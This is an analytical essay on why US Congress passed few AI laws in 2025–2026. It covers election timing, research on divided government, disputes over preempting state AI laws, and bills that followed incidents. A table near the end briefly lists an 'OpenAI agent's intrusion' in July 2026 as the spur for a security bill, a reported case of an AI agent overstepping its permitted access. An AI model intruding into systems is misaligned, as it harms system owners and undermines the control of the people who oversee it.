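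Lack of time may have mattered more to the Thune–Klobuchar draft than to the other proposals. Thune, its sponsor, controlled the Senate floor and thought the president would listen, and the remaining disputes were specific enough to bargain over. With another two or three months before the election, the negotiators might have agreed on, for example, compulsory testing in return for no new rulemaking power, but they might equally have gone on disagreeing. When asked about a committee vote, Cruz said the question was whether the two parties could agree, and he did not mention the date.

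### The weeks after the election

The election on 3 November removed some of these obstacles. Members no longer had to worry about that campaign's advertisements, and the House was due back on 9 November. But Trump was still president, Johnson was still Speaker, and the negotiators still had the same disputes to settle. If only the election had been holding up a bill, an agreement should have come fairly quickly.

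There was still no federal AI standard about a month later, and Smith described one as something the midterm results could bring. Kennedy's prediction about the lame-duck session was correct so far. The delay fits the view that opposition and disagreement mattered more than the campaign.

It is weak evidence, because the election also changed the bargaining. Democrats now knew that they would control both chambers in January, so the gain from waiting no longer depended on who would win. In the senator's calculation above, the chance of winning rises from 70% to 100% and *q* from 21% to 30%. At that *q*, she would still accept a draft worth 4 but would reject one worth 2. According to Smith, technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which suggests that investors thought the result mattered for AI companies too.

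The lame-duck session also left little time for a new bill, because Congress still had to finish spending and the annual defence authorisation. A law passed in those weeks would have been strong evidence that the campaign had been the main obstacle, because little else had changed in the bill's favour. The lack of one is harder to interpret, because it could mean that Trump and Johnson would have blocked a bill at any time, or that Democrats who might have compromised in September no longer saw the need.

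## Does divided government stop laws from passing?

By early December 2026, nearly two years of unified government had not produced a federal AI safety standard. In January 2027, Democrats take over both chambers under a Republican president. Research suggests that divided government makes laws harder to pass, though by less than many people assume, and that it mainly stops bills the president opposes. Political scientists disagree about the size of the effect, partly because some count the laws that pass and others count the proposals that fail.

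### Counting the laws that pass

Divided government was unusual in the first half of the twentieth century. It has been the norm since then, and prevailed two-thirds of the time between 1955 and 1990, according to Binder's *Polarized We Govern?* (2014). In the 1960s the political scientist V. O. Key wrote that divided control ruled out energetic government.

David Mayhew, who had earlier described how members of Congress take positions to win votes, tested whether divided government stops laws from passing in *Divided We Govern* (1991). He listed the important laws of 1946 to 1990, first from newspapers' end-of-year reviews of Congress and then from books and articles in which specialists looked back on the laws that had mattered in their field. He found almost no difference between unified and divided government in the number of important laws passed.

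*The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (Edwards, Barrett and Peake, 1997) reprints Mayhew's count for each Congress from 1947. The table gives the averages and separates out 1961 to 1976, when, in Mayhew's view, the public mood favoured an active government.

| Important laws per Congress | Unified | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–76 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Other years, 1947–90 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| All years, 1947–90 | 12.8 | 11.7 |

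The number of important laws enacted depended far more on the period than on party control. Richard Nixon and a Democratic Congress enacted 22 in 1969 and 1970, as many as Lyndon Johnson and large Democratic majorities had in 1965 and 1966. Mayhew argues that members of Congress want to be re-elected whoever is president, and that crises and shifts in the public mood put pressure on both parties.

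Researchers with longer lists of laws have found a larger effect. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* sorts all 17,663 public laws from that period into four levels of significance. It concludes that divided government reduces the number of landmark laws, and that Mayhew missed this because he combined series of laws that behave differently over time. *Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (2017) goes back to 1789. Unified control was associated with one more significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and four more in the twentieth, but it could not explain the long-term trends. For example, Nixon got far more significant acts from a Democratic Congress in 1969 than William McKinley got from a Republican one in 1897. Benjamin Schneer, who has studied the same question, told the Niskanen Center that divided government reduced the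 total by only a few major laws each term.

None of these counts measures delay or compromise. James Sundquist, one of Mayhew's critics, asked whether the Clean Air Act of 1990 should count as a success, since it came after a 13-year impasse, mostly under divided government. Delay matters especially for bills that follow an incident, because the attention that helped them may be gone within weeks.

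### Counting the proposals that fail

Suppose a Congress under unified government considers 20 important proposals and passes 12. The next Congress, under divided government, considers 30 and also passes 12. The number of laws is the same, but failures have risen from 8 to 18, or from 40% of proposals to 60%. Divided government blocked the ten extra proposals if they would have passed under unified government. But the opposition may have proposed them only because it had just won a majority, in which case they would not have become law either way.

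Edwards and colleagues counted bills that failed, starting with more than 2,000 from 1947 to 1992. They kept those that would have been important if passed and that Congress had seriously considered, usually by holding hearings. Presidents had taken a position on 519 of them. The researchers combined these with Mayhew's list of laws.

| Important legislation, 1947–92 | Unified | Divided |
|---|---|---|
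| Share the president opposed | 12% | 37% |
| Failure rate if the president opposed it | 92% | 94% |
| Failure rate if the president supported it | 54% | 52% |

Once a president had taken a side, divided government made almost no difference to a bill's chances. Its main effect was that Congress produced many more serious bills that the president opposed. After allowing for the state of the budget, the public mood and the president's time in office, Edwards and colleagues estimated that divided government added 6.7 failures of such bills per Congress. In a separate calculation for all bills on which presidents took a position, they put the odds of failure at 1.7 to 1 (roughly 63%) under unified government and about 2.5 to 1 (roughly 71%) under divided government.

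They compared the 6.7 failures with Mayhew's average of about 12 important laws and suggested that unified government would have produced 56% more. That estimate is probably too high. Nearly all the divided Congresses in their data paired a Republican president with Democratic majorities, and a Republican Congress would not have proposed many of the same bills. A majority can also hold hearings on a messaging bill, so hearings don't prove that a bill was serious.

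Sarah Binder drew her list of proposals from a source outside Congress, unsigned editorials in *The New York Times*. She treated issues with at least four editorials as salient and measured gridlock as the share of them that Congress and the president had not dealt with when the Congress ended. In an early version covering 1951 to 1996, which Brookings' *Going Nowhere* summarises, divided government raised gridlock by 8 points, and a large policy gap between the House and Senate raised it by 13.

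When Binder extended the data to 2012, the effect of divided government weakened and narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect is significant again if the Congress of 2003 and 2004 is excluded. In those years, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers but left 60% of the salient issues unresolved, compared with a postwar average of 40% under unified government. A result that depends on one Congress in 33 is fragile. Polarisation and differences between the chambers had clearer effects.

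In Binder's data, Congress failed to act on about 54% of the issues that appeared in only one editorial and about 43% of those that appeared in five or more. This may mean that attention helps, but the difference is small and uncertain, and an editorial board's interests are not the same as the public's. Her measure also counts weak laws as successes, so an AI law that asked companies for voluntary reports would count the same as one that required independent testing.

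In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee measured success against each majority party's own priorities, which they listed using leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers reserved for leaders. *One Obstacle among Many* (Curry and Lee 2022) extended the list to 284 priorities from 1985 to 2020.

| What the majority party got | Unified | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
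| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| Nothing | 43% | 51% |

The difference in outright failure could be due to chance, but the differences in the other two rows are statistically significant. Majorities under divided government pass laws on almost as many of their priorities as majorities under unified government, but they have to give up more to do it. In *Unified or divided government?* (Curry and Lee, 2020), majorities backed down on controversial provisions in 60% of their successes under divided government, compared with 38% under unified government.

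The causes of failure help explain why the totals are so close. Under unified government, the filibuster caused a third of the failures and disagreements within the majority party caused the rest. Under divided government, the opposing party blocked 57% of the failed priorities, through the filibuster, the veto or its control of the other chamber. The share of all priorities that the opposing party blocked therefore doubled from about 14% to 29%, while the share lost to internal disagreement fell from about 29% to 22%. A party may have less reason to argue over the details of a bill that the president will veto anyway.

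Leaders also choose their own priorities and may aim lower when they face a hostile president, which would make divided government look less harmful than it is. Divided government almost completely blocks laws that one party tries to pass over the other's opposition. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee found that a majority got most of what it wanted against the opposition of the other party and its leaders on only ten of 254 priorities. Nine of the ten came under unified government, and the tenth was a set of budget rules that needed no presidential signature.

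### Why the majority party may not decide the outcome

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) offers an explanation for the small effect of party control. He argues that a bill's fate depends on the members whose votes decide whether it survives a filibuster or veto, and these members are rarely party leaders.

In a simple example, 100 legislators are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (very lax AI rules) to 100 (very strict ones), and the president is at 10. Everyone prefers whichever policy is closer to their own position. Ending debate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67.

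Suppose existing policy is at 40. The president will veto anything stricter, so a stricter bill needs 67 votes. The 67 strictest legislators are those above about 33, which makes the legislator at 33 the deciding vote. That legislator thinks existing policy is already too strict, so the veto stands. A laxer bill needs only 60 votes, because the president would sign it. The 60 laxest legislators are those below 60, but the legislator at 60 thinks existing policy is already too lax and helps block the bill. Policy therefore stays at 40, and the same reasoning applies to any existing policy between about 33 and 60.

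Congress can change policies outside that range. If existing policy is at 20, a bill at 45 is closer than existing policy to every member above 32.5, so it gets 67 votes and survives a veto. If existing policy is at 70, Congress can relax it to about 51 with 60 votes and the president's signature.

This calculation doesn't depend on which party has the majority. If a few legislators in the middle switched parties but kept their views, control of the chamber could change, but the range would not. A president at 90 would shift the range to 40 to 67 without changing its width. Elections matter when they bring in people with different views. If voters replaced the ten laxest legislators with ten very strict ones, the range would become 43 to 70. The legislature could then make a policy at 40 stricter, even over a veto.

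The example leaves out the leaders who decide what gets a vote. According to Curry and Lee's summary, Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that a majority party gives its leaders the power to block bills that divide it, as well as to pass laws it can campaign on. If the majority party consisted of the 51 laxest legislators, about 32 of them would prefer existing policy to the bill that would move it from 20 to 45. Their leaders would have good reason to keep the bill off the floor, even though 67 legislators would vote for it. If the stricter half of the chamber had the majority, all its members would prefer the bill and its leaders would schedule it.

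A change of majority can matter a great deal for a bill that has enough votes to pass but can't get a floor vote. In the House, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but members of the majority rarely defy their leaders by signing one.

This may help explain the AI bills of 2026. No federal law required developers to test advanced AI for catastrophic risks, so existing policy was presumably near the lax end of the scale. On Krehbiel's account alone, Congress should have been able to make it somewhat stricter, even over a veto. One explanation for its failure is that Speaker Johnson controlled the House floor. Another is that many members thought existing policy was less lax than it looked, because companies already faced lawsuits, state laws and informal government testing. The scale is also too simple for some disputes, such as the one between Thune and Cantwell,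 who disagreed about who should write the rules as well as how strict they should be.

### Three shocks under divided government

Three well-known cases outside AI suggest that other factors matter more than divided government in whether Congress passes major laws after a disaster. If divided government were the main obstacle, Congress would rarely pass such laws when the parties shared power.

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, was president, and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. The House bill that became the Oil Pollution Act had been introduced eight days before the spill, and Congress had been arguing over the subject for years. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final text, which Bush signed in August 1990. It increased shippers' liability for spills, required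 double hulls on new tankers and left states free to impose stricter liability.

Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Republicans held the presidency and the House, and Democrats held the Senate. The House passed a fairly mild bill on company accounts in April 2002. A stricter Democratic bill was awaiting a vote in the Senate in late June when WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. Three weeks later the Senate passed its bill 97 to 0. President George W. Bush, who had favoured a milder approach, signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on 30 July. It created a board to oversee auditors and made executives certify their companies' accounts.

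In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, and Republicans held the House. Four months later the Senate voted on a proposal from Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, to require background checks for more gun sales. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported wider checks. The proposal failed because it got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

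All three cases happened under divided government, so divided government can't explain why two produced laws and one did not. The gun proposal failed in the Senate, which the president's own party controlled. It never reached the Republican House, which would probably have been the next obstacle.

The strength of the opposition differed more. After the oil spill and the accounting scandals, few members wanted to defend the companies responsible, and further spills and WorldCom's admission kept up the pressure. Gun owners, by contrast, were numerous and well organised in many states, and many of them saw wider checks as a threat to their own rights rather than a penalty for someone else's misconduct. Members from those states risked more by voting yes than by voting no, whatever the national polls showed. In Krehbiel's terms, existing gun policy was within the range that Congress could not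 change, while nearly everyone had come to see the rules on oil spills and company accounts as too weak.

These are famous cases chosen to illustrate a point, not a random sample of disasters. Binder's data support part of the argument more broadly. Eight of the 35 salient issues in 2001 and 2002 arose from the 11 September attacks, and Congress acted on all eight. It failed to act on just under half of the others. Government was divided for most of that Congress, which did not prevent a rapid response to the attacks, but the cooperation did not extend to other subjects.

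An AI bill may therefore have a better chance if an incident leaves few people willing to defend existing policy. Few people openly oppose a bill against publishing sexual deepfakes, but more oppose one that could slow down every major AI developer, including people who fear losing ground to China. A warning about future harm puts less pressure on these opponents than an oil spill that has already happened.

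### AI laws under each kind of control

Since 2019, two Congresses have had divided government and two have had unified government for almost their whole terms. Unified control has had no obvious advantage in passing AI laws. The divided Congress of 2019 and 2020 passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, arguably the most expansive AI law so far. The unified Congress of 2021 and 2022 passed the Advancing American AI Act, on federal agencies' use of AI, as part of a defence act. The divided Congress of 2023 and 2024 enacted about five AI laws. The unified Congress that began in 2025 had enacted one or two by August 2026, depending on how people count its defence act.

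Four Congresses are far too few to measure an effect. Even if party control made no difference, each unified Congress would produce more AI laws than either divided one about one time in six by chance. Interest in AI also grew greatly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the earlier and later Congresses are hard to compare. The last of the four had not yet finished its lame-duck session.

But the failures of 2025 and 2026 show that AI bills can stall without divided government. These failures fit Curry and Lee's finding that most failures under unified control come from disagreements within the majority party. Republican senators backed rival AI bills, while Johnson and Trump resisted new restrictions. The filibuster also contributed, because Thune needed Democratic votes.

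### What changes in January 2027

On 3 January, Democrats will gain the power to choose which bills Congress considers, because they will chair every committee and control the floor schedule in both chambers. Jeffries, who called for slower AI development in September, is in line to become Speaker. Cantwell is in line by seniority to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill spent more than a year. That bill lapses when this Congress ends, but as chair she could schedule a markup of a new version.

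Democrats will also control most of the hearings. Committee chairs choose the subjects and most of the witnesses, and they can subpoena testimony and documents. Many House chairs can issue a subpoena on their own, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. A committee could demand an AI company's internal test results or its messages about a security breach. It may have more trouble enforcing a subpoena against Trump's officials, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who defy Congress.

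The number of major investigations may not rise. Mayhew's original study found that highly publicized investigations were about as common under unified government as under divided government, but Time's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?*, published before the 2006 election, reported that his research showed a dramatic increase under divided control. Either way, Democrats will be able to investigate different subjects than Republicans did. If an insider at an AI company testifies about a hidden danger, the hearing could become an incident and lead to more bills.

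Democrats will still need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and far more to override a veto by Trump. A Senate majority could abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills, as earlier majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. Democrats could then pass a bill without Republican votes, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Disagreement between the House and Senate may become less of an obstacle because one party will control both chambers, as in 2025 and 2026 but not in 2019 to 2020 or 2023 to 2024. Binder's early results suggest that large policy differences between the chambers add more to gridlock than divided government does. Democrats in the two chambers could still disagree, but they should find it easier to agree on a bill's text than a Republican House and a Democratic Senate would.

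Must-pass bills could also carry AI provisions into law. Under divided government in 2019, Congress used spending laws to fund research on gun violence and to raise the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Curry and Lee doubt that many of the measures in those laws could have passed alone. From January, Democratic chairs will write the first drafts of the defence authorisation and the spending bills, so they can include AI provisions from the start. Trump would have to veto a whole bill to stop one of those provisions.

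### Plans and forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Lieu's select committee on AI would be the easiest to carry out of the plans Democrats outlined before the election, because the House can set one up without the Senate or the president. Such committees can usually investigate and recommend but not send bills to the floor, so one might increase attention to AI without bringing a law much closer.

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms might be a turning point for the AI industry and could lead to tougher oversight, closer ties to Europe and a federal standard. Tougher oversight is the most likely of the three, since Democrats can hold hearings without Trump's agreement. A federal standard needs his signature or a veto-proof majority.

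In Edwards and colleagues' data, about 6% of the important bills that presidents opposed under divided government became law, compared with 48% of those they supported. These rates can be used to roughly estimate an AI bill's chances. If there is a 30% chance that Trump will end up supporting the bill, its chance of becoming law is 0.3 × 48% + 0.7 × 6%, or about 19%. If the chance of his support is 60%, the result is about 31%.

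The chances of his support are invented, and the data end in 1992, when the parties were less polarised. The researchers also counted a president's signature as support, so the 48% includes bills that presidents accepted only after winning changes. Still, the calculation suggests that Trump's attitude will matter more than the size of the Democratic majorities, unless they can attract enough Republicans to override his veto. His attitude could also change after a serious AI incident. George W. Bush signed a stricter accounting law than he had wanted after the WorldCom scandal made it politically harder to hold out.

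Every president since the Second World War who won two elections and served out both terms spent the last two years with the other party in control of both chambers of Congress. The results varied widely, so they are only a loose guide. Mayhew counted only 5 important laws in Dwight Eisenhower's last Congress, the fewest of any between 1947 and 1990, but 12 in Ronald Reagan's. Bill Clinton's last Congress was one of the two most deadlocked in Binder's data. Republican majorities did not get most of what they wanted on any of their priorities in Barack Obama's last Congress.

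George W. Bush's last two years are the closest match, because Democrats had just won both chambers in a midterm election under a Republican president. They raised the minimum wage for the first time in a decade by accepting small-business tax breaks that Republicans wanted, and they cut student loan interest rates with bipartisan support. A similar AI deal might combine mandatory testing with something Republicans and AI companies want.

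Bush's last Congress also shows how hard it is to predict which bills will succeed. Before the 2006 election, Time wrote that it was easy to imagine an immigration law with a guest-worker programme, and noted support in both parties for extending health insurance to all children. A Senate filibuster blocked the immigration bill, and Bush twice vetoed an expansion of children's health insurance. In November 2020, Curry and Lee suggested that deals on immigration and policing might be possible even if Joe Biden faced a Republican Senate. Democrats then won the Senate, and efforts on both issues failed under unified government.

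The most obvious concession Democrats could offer in such a deal on AI is a limit on state regulation. Many AI companies want one, but Cantwell has resisted it when the federal standard is weak. Klaassen and colleagues expected the existing patchwork of state AI laws to remain in place after the midterms.

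## Why do disputes over state AI laws hold up federal bills?

A federal law that regulates AI companies can either replace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, or add to them. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also list the state laws that no longer apply. If Congress doesn't address the question, courts decide case by case which state laws still apply, so sponsors can't avoid it by leaving it out of a bill.

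Suppose a federal law requires AI companies to report a serious failure within 15 days, while one state requires it within three. If the federal law is a "floor", companies must still meet the three-day deadline in that state. If it is a "ceiling", the state's deadline no longer applies. AI companies generally want a ceiling, while many state officials and safety groups want a floor. Bills that only cover how federal agencies use AI mostly avoid this dispute, because states don't regulate federal agencies.

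Preemption can divide the parties even on a popular subject. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that a House subcommittee approved 18 bills on children's online safety that month. Sixteen passed by voice vote, but the Kids Online Safety Act and COPPA 2.0 passed only 13–10 and 14–10. Many Democrats objected that the bills' preemption clauses would override stronger state privacy laws. Preemption was not the only reason for the close votes, because both bills were broad and the parties also disagreed about enforcement.

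The issue also splits each party. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, called it the Republicans' biggest internal divide on technology. Republican-led states have been writing their own rules for tech platforms, and many of their representatives in Congress are reluctant to override those rules. Most Democrats defend state laws, but some would give up a few in return for federal safety rules.

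### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. They used budget reconciliation, so the bill needed no Democratic votes in the Senate. The moratorium would have blocked state laws while setting essentially no federal rules in their place.

Reconciliation measures have to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then rejected it, saying it would not protect children and artists well enough. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium.

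Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the moratorium, so even Cruz voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. If all 47 Democrats supported the amendment, it needed only four Republican votes to pass. The Bipartisan Policy Center, in a brief summarised by Longterm Wiki, attributed the near-unanimous opposition to the lack of a federal standard to replace the state laws.

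### The defence bill and the executive order

Trump tried again that November, saying the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence authorisation bill. The industry-backed group Leading the Future began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Its advocacy arm supported preemption even without new federal consumer protections for AI, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

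State officials from both parties objected to preemption. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans suggested letting states keep laws that protect children or prevent fraud. In early December the leaders left preemption out of the defence bill. There was no vote on preemption, so nobody knows how many members would have opposed it. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, had already doubted that industry and the other groups involved could agree on a deal.

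On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband funds, and other agencies were to consider withholding grants. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not target child safety laws.

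A president can sue states and may be able to withhold some funding, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made this point and said his state would keep regulating AI. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable". Democrats and civil liberties groups opposed it too.

The pressure may still have had some effect in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies largely on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado had already delayed the law in 2025, before Trump's order, so legislators might have weakened it anyway. Illinois also passed a safety bill for the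 most advanced models shortly before June 2026, despite the order.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly preempt a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal safety rules in return for preempting some state AI laws. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Laws on how people use AI would have stayed in force, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan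 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

But development and use are hard to separate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, examined how courts might read the clause. If a state requires chatbot operators to prevent sexual conversations with children, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock cited a case in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which California had no power to regulate. He concluded that the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's new one, and might override many states' child safety rules for chatbots.

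Bullock thought the draft's federal safety rules were the best yet proposed, but the preemption clause made it harmful overall. A coalition of Massachusetts groups urged Trahan to reconsider preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against it in her state. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry and labour groups also objected. Neither sponsor appeared to have their party leaders' backing.

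The sponsors never introduced that draft. On 23 July they and four colleagues, three members from each party in total, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in only three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

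In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that preemption would begin immediately, even though the federal auditing system would take years to set up. The new bill had also dropped the three-year limit, so preemption would be permanent unless Congress changed the law. Preemption was also an issue in the Senate's separate AI safety talks that September.

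After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan moved further from the June draft. On 19 November she published a plan for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast described the FRONTIER Act as the leading House bill and said it was being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. The version introduced in July will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass it by then.

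### One national standard or many state laws?

The industry usually argues for a national standard on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. R Street's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* counted more than 1,000 state and local AI measures pending in 2025. This argument is weaker for rules that cover only the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits, for example, would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, which can afford to comply with several reporting rules.

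A better argument is that the federal government can do things states can't. Under Illinois's law, AI companies pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The June draft would have let a federal agency license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones, and let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for companies' safety plans. California's law has no such standards, and Bullock says xAI complies with it by publishing a cursory, general plan.

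Another objection to state AI laws is that they can affect people who can't vote in the state that passed them. A company usually trains one model and sells it across the country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone.

The best argument for letting states regulate AI is that they have passed safety laws for advanced AI and Congress has not. Congress can also copy from state laws, and Bullock found that parts of the June draft's transparency section came almost word for word from California's. If AI becomes more dangerous, states could respond in their next legislative session, while a weak federal standard that states couldn't exceed might stay in place for years because it would be hard to amend.

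A national standard could keep some of the benefits of state involvement. Trahan's June draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, so enforcement would not have depended entirely on one administration. But the attorneys general could have enforced only the rules Congress wrote.

The case for a national standard is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks from a few advanced models, where federal expertise matters most. States can address harms such as unsafe chatbots for children without running a complicated auditing system, so the case for state laws is strongest there. Both points favour a narrow preemption clause like the FRONTIER Act's over the one in the June draft.

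### What each side gets if no bill passes

Developers and safety advocates both compare a proposed deal with what they would get without one. Developers would face more state laws, while advocates would keep the laws they have and could try to pass stronger ones. So an offer that looks generous compared with having no rules may still be worse for advocates than no deal.

Suppose state laws provide 5 units of protection. Each unit costs developers 1, and complying with several slightly different laws adds 3 to their total. Without a federal law, the public gets 5 units of protection and developers pay 8.

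| Outcome | Protection | Cost to developers | Better than no deal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 5 | 8 | |
| Moratorium with no federal rules | 0 | 0 | Developers |
| Weak federal law as a ceiling | 2 | 2 | Developers |
| Strong federal law as a ceiling | 6 | 6 | Both |
| Strong federal law as a floor | 6 or more | 6 or more | Advocates, and developers if states add little |

Both sides gain from any ceiling worth between 5 and 8, because the 3 units spent on duplication protect nobody. Developers would prefer a law close to 5 and advocates one close to 8, so they could still argue for months over a deal that would help both.

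New state laws shift the range of deals both sides would accept. If they raise protection to 7 and the cost of duplication to 4, developers face a total burden of 11 without a deal. Developers should then accept any ceiling below 11, while advocates should reject anything below 7, including the law worth 6 that would once have suited both.

Advocates who expect this may reject the law worth 6 today, because a permanent ceiling would block the stronger state laws they hope to pass later. Bullock worried about this with the June draft, although it would have preempted state laws for only three years. He expected states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that had been politically unrealistic in 2026.

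Trump's executive order lowers the range of ceilings that both sides would accept if they think it will work. Suppose both see a 50% chance that lawsuits and funding threats will wipe out the state laws. Without a deal, advocates can expect only 2.5 units of protection and developers can expect to pay 4, so both would accept a ceiling between 2.5 and 4. But if developers see a 50% chance and advocates are sure the order will fail, developers will accept nothing above 4 and advocates nothing below 5. They can't make a deal, although both would gain from one if they agreed about the order's chances. A clear court ruling could therefore make a compromise easier, whichever side won.

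The numbers are invented, and neither side is as united as the calculation assumes. AI companies and their backers, for example, funded opposing groups in the 2026 campaign. If child safety groups lost state chatbot laws under a broad ceiling and got nothing from new rules on catastrophic risk, they would have reason to fight a deal that AI safety groups liked. Bullock thought most AI safety advocates, and some child safety groups, would support or tolerate the June draft if its sponsors made clear that it replaced only state laws on catastrophic risk.

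Delay can also hurt advocates. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Bullock argued that without a new law, the government would keep improvising its response to serious dangers, and that the expertise to do better takes years to build.

The same episode gave developers another reason to want a law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only after making a written finding, although a temporary order could come sooner. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the company could challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Developers might accept somewhat stricter safety rules in return for these protections,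 even if the law did less to limit the states.

### Bargaining after the election

Democrats control both the House and Senate in 2027, so they have less reason to accept a federal law that preempts stricter state AI rules. But Trump can still veto a law that sets minimum standards and lets every state add stricter ones. Such a law would not provide the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the White House asked Congress for in March 2026. Even while Republicans controlled Congress, WLF (2026), the blog of the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, had argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise.

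One compromise would combine the FRONTIER Act's narrow ceiling with the June draft's three-year limit, and delay preemption until the federal audits were running. This would address ARI's complaints about timing and permanence and leave states free to regulate other harms. Developers would have to follow the state safety laws for longer and bargain again when the ceiling expired, but they would have one set of rules on catastrophic risk for a few years. Trump might still consider those rules too strict, since his objections to AI regulation in September went well beyond the cost of complying with different state laws.

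## Which AI measures became law after an incident, and what set them apart?

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, avoided the dispute over state laws. Nearly every state already had a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, and the Act added a federal crime and left those laws in place. By August 2026, it was the only AI law the 119th Congress had enacted apart from the annual defence act.

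Other incidents produced or revived bills on deceptive election material, chatbots, AI security, chip exports and lawsuits over deepfakes. None had become law by August, and by early December only the chip bills looked close.

| Measure | Incident | First bill | Furthest point reached | Who carried or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Fake nudes at schools, October 2023 | June 2024 | Law in May 2025, 19 months after the incident | Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Melania Trump carried it |
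| DEFIANCE Act | Taylor Swift images, January 2024; Grok images, January 2026 | January 2024 | Senate passage in July 2024 and January 2026 | House leaders held no vote |
| Election-deepfake bills | New Hampshire robocall, January 2024 | September 2023 | Senate committee approval in May 2024 | Deb Fischer objected |
| GUARD Act | Teenagers' deaths, 2024 and 2025 | October 2025 | No law; the House passed related rules in June 2026 | The two chambers did not pass the same bill |
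| Secure AI Development Act | OpenAI agent's intrusion, July 2026 | May 2024, in an earlier version | Introduction | It stalled with the Senate's other AI safety bills |
| Three chip-export bills | Nvidia scandal, November 2026 | May 2025 | Committee leaders' approval for the final defence bill | Tim Scott gave the last approval |

### How the Take It Down Act became law

In October 2023, a student in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photos of girls at his school into fake nudes, which spread on Snapchat. That same month, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, discovered that boys there had done much the same thing. Some of the girls and their mothers began to campaign for a law. One Texas family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the images. Senator Ted Cruz said the company removed them only after his office called.

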